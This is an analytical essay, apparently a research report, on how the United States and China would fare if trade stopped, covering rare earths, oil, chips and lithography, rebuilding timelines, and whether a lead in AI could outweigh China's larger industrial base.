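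American oil refining depends on lanthanum, a rare earth, from China. Refineries use catalysts containing lanthanum to turn heavy oil into petrol and diesel, and they have to keep adding fresh catalyst. The Center on Global Energy Policy finds that the United States has taken about 64% of China's lanthanum oxide exports since 2023. The material costs only about $1 a kilogram, so few companies outside China make it. The ore at Mountain Pass contains plenty of lanthanum, and the US government could pay to separate it at a loss. If it acted too slowly, fuel production could fall within months.

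### China without any imports

China makes far more of its own magnets, circuit boards, transformers and ordinary machine parts than the United States does, so fewer of its factories would stop in the first weeks. But Honda's closures at the end of 2025 show that some Chinese factories are vulnerable. Those that need high-grade car chips, Japanese controllers or precision bearings would probably stop within one to three months.

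| Time after the halt | Likely failure in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 months | Some factories run out of foreign chips and precision parts | Documented for Honda in 2025, inferred for others |
| 1–2 months | Many copper smelters run out of concentrate | Inference |
| About 2 months | Steelworks use up imported iron ore | Inference from port stocks |
| 2–3 months | Hospitals and other users run short of helium | Inference |
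| 3–6 months | Oil stocks run out | Inference |
| 3–12 months | Huawei runs out of foreign memory for accelerators | Inference; size of stock uncertain |
| Under a year | SMIC runs out of photoresist for 7nm chips | Inference from storage life |
| Years | Imported scanners and precision machine tools wear out | Inference |

Chinese ports have recently held about 150 million tonnes of iron ore, or roughly six weeks' imports, and steelworks keep more. Once these stocks ran out, steel production could fall by about two-thirds, but China could divert steel from construction to building machines. Copper would be harder to spare, although China would no longer need it for exported motors, appliances and cables.

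China's most serious shortage would probably be oil. Before the war in the Gulf, outside estimates put its crude stocks at more than a billion barrels. A billion barrels would replace imports of 11 million barrels a day for about 90 days. If the government cut oil use by a third, the daily shortfall would drop to about 6 million barrels, and the same stock would last almost six months.

Coal would keep most of China's power stations running, so its data centres would be fairly safe, but mines, farms and lorries would have to share much less diesel. A naval blockade would be less severe than the complete halt considered here, because it would leave the pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan open.

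China's AI chip production would decline in stages. Once foreign memory ran out, Huawei could finish only as many accelerators as China's own memory production allowed. Some months later, SMIC might have to stop its 7nm lines for lack of photoresist. Plants that make simpler chips would be less affected.

China's imported scanners would wear out much more slowly. If the MATCH Act becomes law and the US government refuses most servicing permits, that decline could begin while the rest of China's trade continues.

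## How long would it take each country to fill its gaps?

At recent speeds, the United States would need three to eight years to build most of the mines, refineries and factories it lacks, and probably more than ten to make its own EUV scanners. China will make two-thirds of the advanced chips it needs by 2035, according to one forecast, though probably with many foreign tools. Advanced AI could shorten these times considerably, but people or robots would still have to put up buildings, install machines and learn to run them.

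### Mines, refineries and factories

The times in this table come from past projects and from the published schedules of current ones.

| Task | Needed by | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth mine outside China | United States | About 8 years | Up to $1 billion or more |
| Refinery or smelter | United States | 4–5 years | $1 billion to $7 billion |
| Factory for 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year | United States | About 3 years | Over $1 billion |
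| Factory for large transformers | United States | About 3 years | About $460 million |
| Advanced chip plant | Both | About 2 years in China and 4 in the United States, plus time to raise yields | $10 billion to $20 billion or more |
| EUV scanner | Both | About 12 years from ASML's demonstration machines to advanced mass production | Over €6 billion for ASML's own research |

The magnet row describes a factory that MP Materials plans to build in Texas, and the transformer row describes one that Hitachi Energy is building in Virginia. The refinery row covers a rare-earth refinery in Australia and Korea Zinc's smelter in Tennessee.

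The estimate of eight years for a mine comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *China strikes at West's softest rare earths spot* quotes Goldman Sachs analysts who say it could take up to ten. An older IEA analysis found that major mines of all kinds that opened between 2010 and 2019 took an average of more than 16 years to go from discovery to first production. Exploration and studies took more than 12 of those years. The United States could skip some of that work for deposits it already knows about.

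All these times assume that builders can buy equipment abroad. IEA warns that equipment for refining rare earths and making magnets can take several years to obtain, because few companies outside China make it. China has also restricted exports of much of this technology since December 2023. According to IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), only one company outside China sells machines for spreading dysprosium along the grain edges of a magnet, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. Refineries outside today's leading countries cost from 20% to over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run.

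Money is a fairly small obstacle. The IEA estimates that it would take about $60 billion over the next decade for the world outside China to produce all the magnet rare earths it needs. Nearly half would go to refineries and about a third to magnet factories. TSMC and Micron plan to spend several times that total on chip plants in the United States.

The United States could make up much of its rare earth shortage by 2030. *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* cites a Reuters analysis in which domestic sources meet about 95% of American demand by then, if companies complete every current project and expansion on schedule. But the country would still depend on China for heavy rare earths, and the forecast does not include the extra demand from a growth explosion. Building ten million humanoid robots a year, Tesla's eventual goal, would take about 30,000 tonnes of magnets,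 three times the planned output of MP's new factory.

### What would a complete chip industry cost?

In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, estimated what every major region would have to spend to make all its own chips. Their study, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, put the initial investment at about $1 trillion, including $350–420 billion for the United States and $175–250 billion for China. It also estimated that chip prices would rise by 35–65%.

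These figures are now much too low, because they are based on demand in 2019, before the boom in AI chips. TSMC and Micron alone have announced plans to invest more than $400 billion in the United States, mostly in processor and memory plants, and none of it will pay for a lithography industry. In a 2024 study, the same two organisations forecast that chipmakers would invest about $2.3 trillion in plants worldwide by 2032, but they did not repeat the self-sufficiency estimate.

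Goldman Sachs' forecasts for China give a more recent idea of the cost. Eastmoney's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026) reports that the bank expects China's chip industry to invest $82 billion in 2030, 79% more than it predicted a year earlier. If investment grows by 10–20% a year until then, the total for 2026–30 will be roughly $300–340 billion. That is well above the 2021 estimate for complete self-sufficiency, yet Goldman expects China to be short of advanced chips in 2035.

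### China's plan and the 66% forecast

On 15 September 2026, the Chinese government published its 2026–30 plan for electronics manufacturing. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the plan's top priority for basic industry is "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits". Analysts told the newspaper that this covers design, design software, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and materials. The plan aims for electronics industry revenue of 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, but it apparently sets no target for the share of chips or tools made in China. Chinese companies could reach the revenue target while importing their best chips and scanners.

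One of the analysts, Zhang Xiaorong, named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the main weaknesses. Zhang said Chinese alternatives exist for many other steps but perform worse. Another analyst predicted China would solve these problems by the end of 2030. That looks too early for lithography, since people close to China's EUV project expect it to produce its first working chips only around then.

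In August 2026 Goldman predicted that China would make 66% of the wafers it needs at 7nm and below in 2035, up from 8% in 2025. Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026) reports that Goldman expects demand to grow by 17% a year to 619,000 wafers a month, mainly because of AI servers. Goldman also expects CXMT to meet half of China's demand for DRAM in 2028.

快科技's *10年逆袭增长8倍！中国大陆先进制程自给率将达66%* (2026) reports that Goldman assumes SMIC will add capacity for 30,000–50,000 advanced wafers a month every year until 2031, and 20,000 every year after that. Goldman also assumes that SMIC's yield will rise from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, and that China's total supply will grow by 46% a year to reach 410,000 wafers a month.

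Those growth rates imply that China supplied about 9,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 by the end of that year. The figures agree if Goldman counts only the share of each wafer that works, and that share was a fifth. In that case, China would need capacity for about 550,000 wafers a month in 2035, because a quarter of its chips would still fail. SMIC's additions would bring it to between 300,000 and 425,000, so Huawei and other companies would have to build the rest.

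The forecast also counts chips made in China with foreign tools. Goldman expects Chinese toolmakers to have only 38% of their home market by value in 2028, up from 26% in 2025. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, but it still leaves foreign companies with most of the market. As Yu (2026) argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, making enough advanced chips and making the scanners that print them are separate problems.

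If a Chinese immersion scanner could process 1,500 7nm wafers a month, China would need about 370 scanners to process 550,000 a month. Aishengna plans to build 20 in 2027, and at that rate it would need 18 years to build them all. China therefore probably can't reach 66% on Goldman's schedule without foreign scanners, which the MATCH Act would make harder to buy and maintain.

Even the supply of 410,000 wafers a month forecast for 2035 would not support a growth explosion for long. Goldman's growth rate implies that China needed about 129,000 a month in 2025. If demand doubled every year from that level, it would pass 410,000 in 20 months.

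### How much faster could AI make it?

AI might speed up rebuilding even before there are many robots, by telling people what to do. Forethought imagines manual workers wearing cameras and microphones so that an AI can advise them as they work, and estimates that this could double output per worker. Better management could triple output, since the best firms are about three times as productive as the average one. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to ten.

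This would help most where a lack of skilled workers limits production, as it often does in transformer factories, where people wind many of the coils by hand. But a tenfold increase across the whole economy is unlikely, because some of the best firms' advantage comes from better machines, and extra workers can't increase a chip plant's output if its scanners already run around the clock.

AI could also help recover missing know-how. The IEA lists several kinds of knowledge that are scarce outside China, such as how to wash heavy rare earths out of clay and exactly how different elements separate in each liquid. An AI could search old patents and papers, simulate the chemistry and choose the most useful experiments. It would probably have more trouble with EUV mirrors, because much less about them is public and Zeiss's staff hold much of the skill.

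Redesigning products can reduce the need for a missing input. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and companies worked together to use less of these metals, and the country's demand for them fell by 30%. An AI that could redesign thousands of motors at once might make a similar cut much sooner, though factories would still have to make and test the new motors.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of a project consists of research and planning. If these take P years, physical work takes B years, and AI makes the research and planning s times as fast, the whole project takes

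P / s + B

years. For IEA's average mine, with about 12 years of exploration and studies and 4 of construction, a tenfold speed-up would cut the total from 16 years to a little over 5. A magnet factory that needs one year of planning and two of construction would still take 2.1 years instead of 3. The mine's figure is optimistic, because exploration includes drilling and governments can be slow to grant permits.

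Chip plants have a further delay because engineers must wait to see whether a change has worked. If defects fall at random, raising the yield from 23% to 50% requires cutting the average number of defects per die by about half. Goldman expects this to take SMIC four years. A batch takes three months, so SMIC could run 16 in a row in that time and would need to cut defects by just under 5% with each. If AI learned enough from each batch to cut them by 15%, SMIC would need only five batches, or 15 months. Real plants run many batches at once and inspect wafers along the way, so they might be faster, but probably not fast enough to finish in a few weeks.

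Binder points out that AI systems have begun to prove long-standing open problems in mathematics. A computer can check such a proof quickly, but engineers have to test a new photoresist in a chip plant to find out whether it works. AI's progress in mathematics and programming is therefore a poor guide to how fast it could replace Japan's chemical industry.

Equipment queues would remain too, especially for large transformers and gas turbines. The government could move the most important projects to the front, but others would then wait longer. Shortening the wait for everyone would require more transformer and turbine factory capacity, and adding it would take machine tools, castings and special steel.

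### Four years to double electricity output

Binder's transition model follows the American economy from its present mix of industries to one that can double every year. He assumes that AI and robots can already replace human labour in every industry. The model finds the investments across 71 industries that bring the economy to its fastest-growing mix soonest without reducing current consumption. He uses electricity and other utilities as the main measure of progress because every industry needs energy and the supply is slow to expand.

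If plants ran around the clock and new ones started operating as soon as they were paid for, utilities' output would double in 2.4 years. Allowing about six months for construction and five weeks for installing equipment raises this to about four years. The next doubling would take about two more years, because by then the economy would be making far more machinery and metal.

Spending more would not remove the initial delay. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output makes no difference in the model, because the industries that make machines can't expand faster. Scrapping shops and offices for their materials saves a few months at most. Reinvesting much less slows the economy, but the first doubling still takes less than seven years with 30% reinvested and a one-year construction delay.

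These times depend on existing imports continuing, as they do in the model. If trade stopped, the country would lose those imports and would have no existing plants to make some of the products it needed.

The model, for example, has about 20 million robots after four years. If each robot needs 3 kilograms of magnets, together they would need 60,000 tonnes, which MP's planned factory would take six years to make. The shortage of large transformers would similarly limit electricity supply.

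Four years is therefore probably too short for the United States alone. Two or three extra years seem plausible for products that American engineers know how to make, but this is a rough guess. Computing power could take far longer to start doubling if the country had to invent its own EUV scanner first. Binder has not modelled China's transition, but China would probably find the early part easier because it already makes much more machinery and metal.

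### Missing plants and missing technologies

Most of the American gaps are plants whose methods are well known, such as smelters, transformer works, and factories for circuit boards and solar cells. American companies used to run more of these plants and still run a few. China has fewer gaps, but they include some of the hardest products to make: EUV scanners, immersion scanners as good as ASML's, the best photoresists, and the most accurate machine tools. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that Chinese foundries can now fill their plants and earn money on older chips, but that China still lags in lithography, high-end measuring tools, and leading-edge production.

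A government can speed up work on a known kind of plant by paying for more builders and equipment, until its projects compete for the same cranes and transformers. But it can't be nearly as sure of getting a new technology by a particular date. China could spend twice as much on its EUV project and still not get the mirrors smooth enough.

Lithography is an important exception, because the United States lacks it too. China is ahead in immersion scanners because it has begun to make complete ones, but the United States has a better starting point for EUV.

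Filling some other American gaps requires new know-how as well as new factories. Photoresist needs new recipes, and few companies outside China have separated heavy rare earths on a large scale. High-bandwidth memory is easier in this respect, because Micron already knows how to make it.

China's most urgent gaps are in natural resources. It lacks enough oil, rich iron ore and copper, and research cannot improve its deposits. It could switch from diesel to electric lorries and from copper to aluminium, but it would then have to replace a huge number of vehicles and machines. This task resembles the American one, because the methods are known and the difficulty is how much must be replaced.

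With its allies, the United States would already have nearly all the hard technologies. It would mainly still need to build enough refineries and magnet factories, which will take "years, not months", according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Current plans would still fall well short in 2035. According to the IEA, the projects that companies outside China had announced by early 2026 would mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths that year but turn only about 18,000 tonnes into magnets.

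## Does a lead in AI outweigh a larger industrial base?

A lead in AI can outweigh a larger industrial base if it lets a country start doubling its output early enough. If output doubled every year, the United States alone would need a head start of between eight months and nearly four years to match China, depending on how one measures industry. With its allies, it would need about fifteen months at most. But better AI doesn't guarantee an earlier start, because the leader still has to build the robots and factories. Some researchers think China could build them faster, even if it got advanced AI later.

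### The case for computing power

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that computing power will decide the competition. It points out that AI models have improved for more than a decade as developers used more computing power. A developer with more chips can also run more experiments and find better training methods, and this advantage should compound as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic expects better AI to speed up work on semiconductors and advanced materials too.

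Estimates cited by Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones as of May 2026. Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to 12–24 months by 2028 if the US government tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with those developers and would benefit from such policies, but the United States clearly leads in computing power.

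Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that clusters in the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, while those in China had 15%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone was expected to add 23 million in 2026, so the total has probably more than doubled since.

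The gap in new production is wider still. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, though the forecast predates Huawei's decision to bring forward its next chips. Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

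All these forecasts assume that American companies can keep buying chips from Asia. If all trade stopped, the American lead would stop growing, because the United States makes no high-bandwidth memory.

### The case for factories

How much the American lead matters depends on what AI progress will require. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what happens once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The systems could write better software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chip plants. The table shows how far each kind of progress might go before reaching physical limits. "Effective" computing power counts better software as if it were extra chips.

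| What AI improves | Main delay | Possible gain in effective computing power | Countries best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 10 trillion times | United States |
| Chip technology | Many months to put new designs into production | A further million times | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Number of chips | Years to build plants | A further 100,000 times | Many, including China and the Gulf states |

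Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% chance that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The chance rises to about 90% with better chips and more chip plants too. Both estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

If better software were enough, the United States could pull far ahead of China using only the chips it already had. A halt in trade would hardly matter at first, since running a data centre takes few imports. But even an AI far better than China's would still need machines to build what it designed.

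In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons they might. Authoritarian governments may be able to hold down consumption and reinvest more of their countries' output, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. China already invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share.

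A country that saves more than its rival could still need years to overcome a large head start. Suppose growth is 0.79 a year with full reinvestment, as in Binder's model, and falls in proportion to the share of output that people consume. A country that reinvested 80% of its output would then grow at 0.63 a year, and one that reinvested 60% would grow at 0.47. If the first country started with a quarter of the second's output, it would catch up in just under nine years. By then the second country's economy would have grown more than 60-fold, and both countries might have run short of copper or energy long before.

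The gap in saving between the United States and China might also shrink. If Americans kept consuming the same amount while output grew fivefold, consumption would fall from about 80% of output to 16%, leaving 84% for investment and replacing worn-out equipment. The United States could therefore reinvest nearly as much as China without anyone becoming poorer, but voters would have to let almost all the new output go into more machines.

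Anthropic partly accepts the argument for a larger industrial base. It considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but says China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy. It also notes that Beijing gives high priority to "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. The two sides mainly disagree about how long a lead in AI would last and how much industry it could replace.

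### What a head start is worth

If two economies both double every T years and one starts h years before the other, the head start multiplies its relative size by

2^(h/T).

With output doubling every year, a two-year head start is worth a factor of four. A one-year head start is worth a factor of two, so it would exactly offset a rival's industrial base that was twice as large. More generally, if the rival's base is R times as large, the head start needed to draw level is

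h = T × log₂ R.

The table applies this to the size of Chinese industry relative to industry in the United States and in the G7+, which includes the United States. It assumes that output doubles every year.

| Measure of industry | China relative to the United States | Head start the United States needs | China relative to the G7+ | Head start the G7+ needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 1.6 times | 8 months | 0.6 times | None |
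| Vehicles made | 2.9 times | 19 months | 0.7 times | None |
| Industrial robots installed | 9 times | 38 months | 2 times | 12 months |
| Steel made | 12 times | 44 months | 2.4 times | 15 months |

Vehicle production is probably the best of these measures. By that measure, a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would be enough for the United States alone to draw level with China, but a 12-month lead would not. A six-month lead would multiply American output by only 1.4, too little to draw level by any of the four measures. If economies doubled every two years, all the required leads would be twice as long.

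These calculations count a head start from the time an economy begins to double every year, which may be long after its AI becomes good enough. In Binder's model, the United States needs about four years to double its electricity output, and China would probably need less. If the United States got the necessary AI 18 months before China but took two years longer to build up its machinery industry, China would begin doubling six months earlier.

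China might also get the AI sooner than its own research would allow. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly by using smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad and copying the behaviour of American models. A complete halt in trade would end most of the smuggling and renting. It would do less to stop the theft of a finished model, because a model is only a very large file.

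### When a lead widens by itself

A head start makes one economy larger by a fixed factor, and the factor stays the same as long as both economies grow at the same rate. In his Forethought post, Davidson instead lets larger economies grow faster, using the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is always k times its output, so the growth rate doubles whenever output does. This might happen if a larger economy could do more research and so improve its technology faster.

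Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 3% a year, another starts with the remaining 40% and a growth rate of 2%, and k is 0.05. In the table, 1.00 is world output at the start.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Rival's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3% | 0.40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 4% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 63% |
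| 20 | 1.50 | 7.5% | 0.67 | 3% | 69% |
| 30 | 6.00 | 30% | 1.00 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 60.00 | 300% | 1.18 | 6% | 98% |

Very little seems to happen for two decades, and then the leader pulls away in a few years. The leader's output would become infinite four months after the last row, so the formula must stop working before then. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its rivals could catch up, unless it had used its lead to take resources such as solar energy in space.

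In Binder's model, a larger economy grows no faster than a smaller one with the same technology, and eventually grows more slowly as its ores get worse. Whether a lead widens on its own therefore depends on how quickly technology improves as an economy grows, and on whether the leader can keep the improvements to itself.

Davidson's calculation treats each country as a separate economy. If countries trade, each can use what the others make, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, its share would fall to 10% after 20 years under the same formula with k at 0.05. To be sure of outgrowing everyone else, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output, because only then is it larger than all its rivals combined.

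Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark after it develops advanced AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. The comparison is loose, since Britain's rise took well over a century and other countries began copying its machines long before that rise ended. The United States and its allies together have a simpler route because they already produce more than half of world output.

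Copying is also the objection Davidson finds most convincing. American AI companies could earn the most by selling their services to places with factories and workers, so their AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German plants. Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after advanced AI arrives, even if the country has a big lead in AI. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

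### RAND's simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models a contest between a leading bloc and a following one. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware (chips, data centres and energy). In half the runs, it also tracks a gap in other capital, which adjusts slowly. Together, these gaps determine the difference in income between the blocs.

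If x is the gap in AI quality and z the gap in use, both measured as logarithms, then after the initial head start x changes each year by

ax + bz.

The number a is positive if better AI helps create still better AI faster than the follower can copy it, and negative if copying is faster. The number b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI. Better AI also leads to wider use, higher income pays for more hardware, and a shortage of hardware limits use. A lead can therefore grow even when a is negative, if the leader keeps spending its extra income on hardware and learns enough from using AI.

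Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing most of the inputs at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half the runs, capital moved quickly to wherever it was most productive, and in the other half it moved slowly.

| Head start | Gap eventually closes, fast capital | Gap eventually closes, slow capital | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, fast capital | 100-fold income gap within 20 years, slow capital |
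|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an enormous income gap more likely but hardly changes how often the gap closes. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half of all runs. The value of *a* was positive in 96% of those runs, and in almost all of the other 4%, the gap came from reinvesting income in hardware. In runs where the gap was widening but had not reached 100 times, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

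These percentages are a poor guide to how likely such outcomes are, because they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. The number a was drawn at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and in this model the gap always widens when a is positive. Sytsma based the upper limit partly on assumptions that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. The study presents the results as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast.

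The simulations are more useful for comparing a follower's options. Once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, Sytsma let the follower try to restrict the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases when a was negative, but in only 12% when it was positive. Restricting the use of the leader's AI in other countries was much less effective. China's controls on magnets and rare earths resemble the first strategy. They would be most effective against an American lead that depended on building more hardware, and least effective against one that came from software that kept improving itself.

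The model can't represent the loss of an essential input, because each bloc produces a single good and a rich bloc can always turn some of it into more hardware. In reality, the United States can't produce high-bandwidth memory without a plant that makes it, however much it spends, and China can't turn steel into EUV mirrors. The study also leaves out trade in goods, so neither bloc has imports to lose.

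The leader in these simulations also never starts with less hardware than the follower. The United States could have less than China if a long halt in trade stopped it from making accelerators while China expanded production. Suppose US AI were twice as good as China's, but the United States had half the hardware and could use AI only half as widely. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.5, US AI would go from twice as good as China's to about 1.6 times as good in a year. Whether this could happen depends on how much AI developers learn from wide use, for which Sytsma found no historical evidence.

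### What allies change

In a Rhodium Group study, Goujon and colleagues argue that the United States can't match China's scale alone and that only a coalition can. Chinese companies have a huge home market, largely protected from foreign competition, and enough factories to supply it. Large sales let them cut costs and pay for research and bigger plants. No single Western market provides as much demand, so they recommend that the United States and its partners agree on common standards and buy from each other.

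Demand would be much less of a problem in a growth explosion. Companies would buy as many robots, transformers and chips as anyone could make, so an American magnet plant wouldn't need Chinese or European customers to cover its costs. But the United States would still be short of factories. Allies would help mainly by supplying machines and parts from plants that already run, saving the United States the years it would take to build its own.

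A coalition is also harder to hold together than a country. Goujon and colleagues acknowledge that its members take different positions on China, and the European objections to the MATCH Act show how quickly they can disagree. Davidson illustrates another difficulty by imagining 100 people who control equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them shut out the other 49 and outgrew them, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Smaller allies might therefore hesitate to join a bloc that the United States could eventually leave. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

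Geography is probably a bigger risk, because Taiwan and South Korea, the coalition's main sources of advanced processors and memory, are both close to China. A war over Taiwan is the conflict most likely to stop trade with China, and it could cut the United States off from Chinese magnets and Taiwanese chips at the same time. The combined capacity of the United States and all its allies is therefore a poor guide to what the United States could draw on in that war.

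Goujon and colleagues also consider China the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency on its own, though that path could be long, especially in lithography. They treat energy mainly as electricity for data centres, where China is strong, so they say much less about its dependence on imported oil.

Goujon and colleagues also count China's dependence on exports as a weakness, because its factories could be left with unused capacity if other countries stopped buying. That would be a serious problem in an ordinary economy, but in a growth explosion China could use the same factories to make machines for itself. Losing foreign customers would therefore do far less harm than losing foreign ore and oil.

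China could also form a bloc with countries outside the G7+. Russia and the Gulf states could supply oil, Brazil iron ore, Congo cobalt and Indonesia nickel. These partners would fill most of China's gaps in natural resources if shipments could still get through, but they couldn't provide EUV scanners or the best photoresists.
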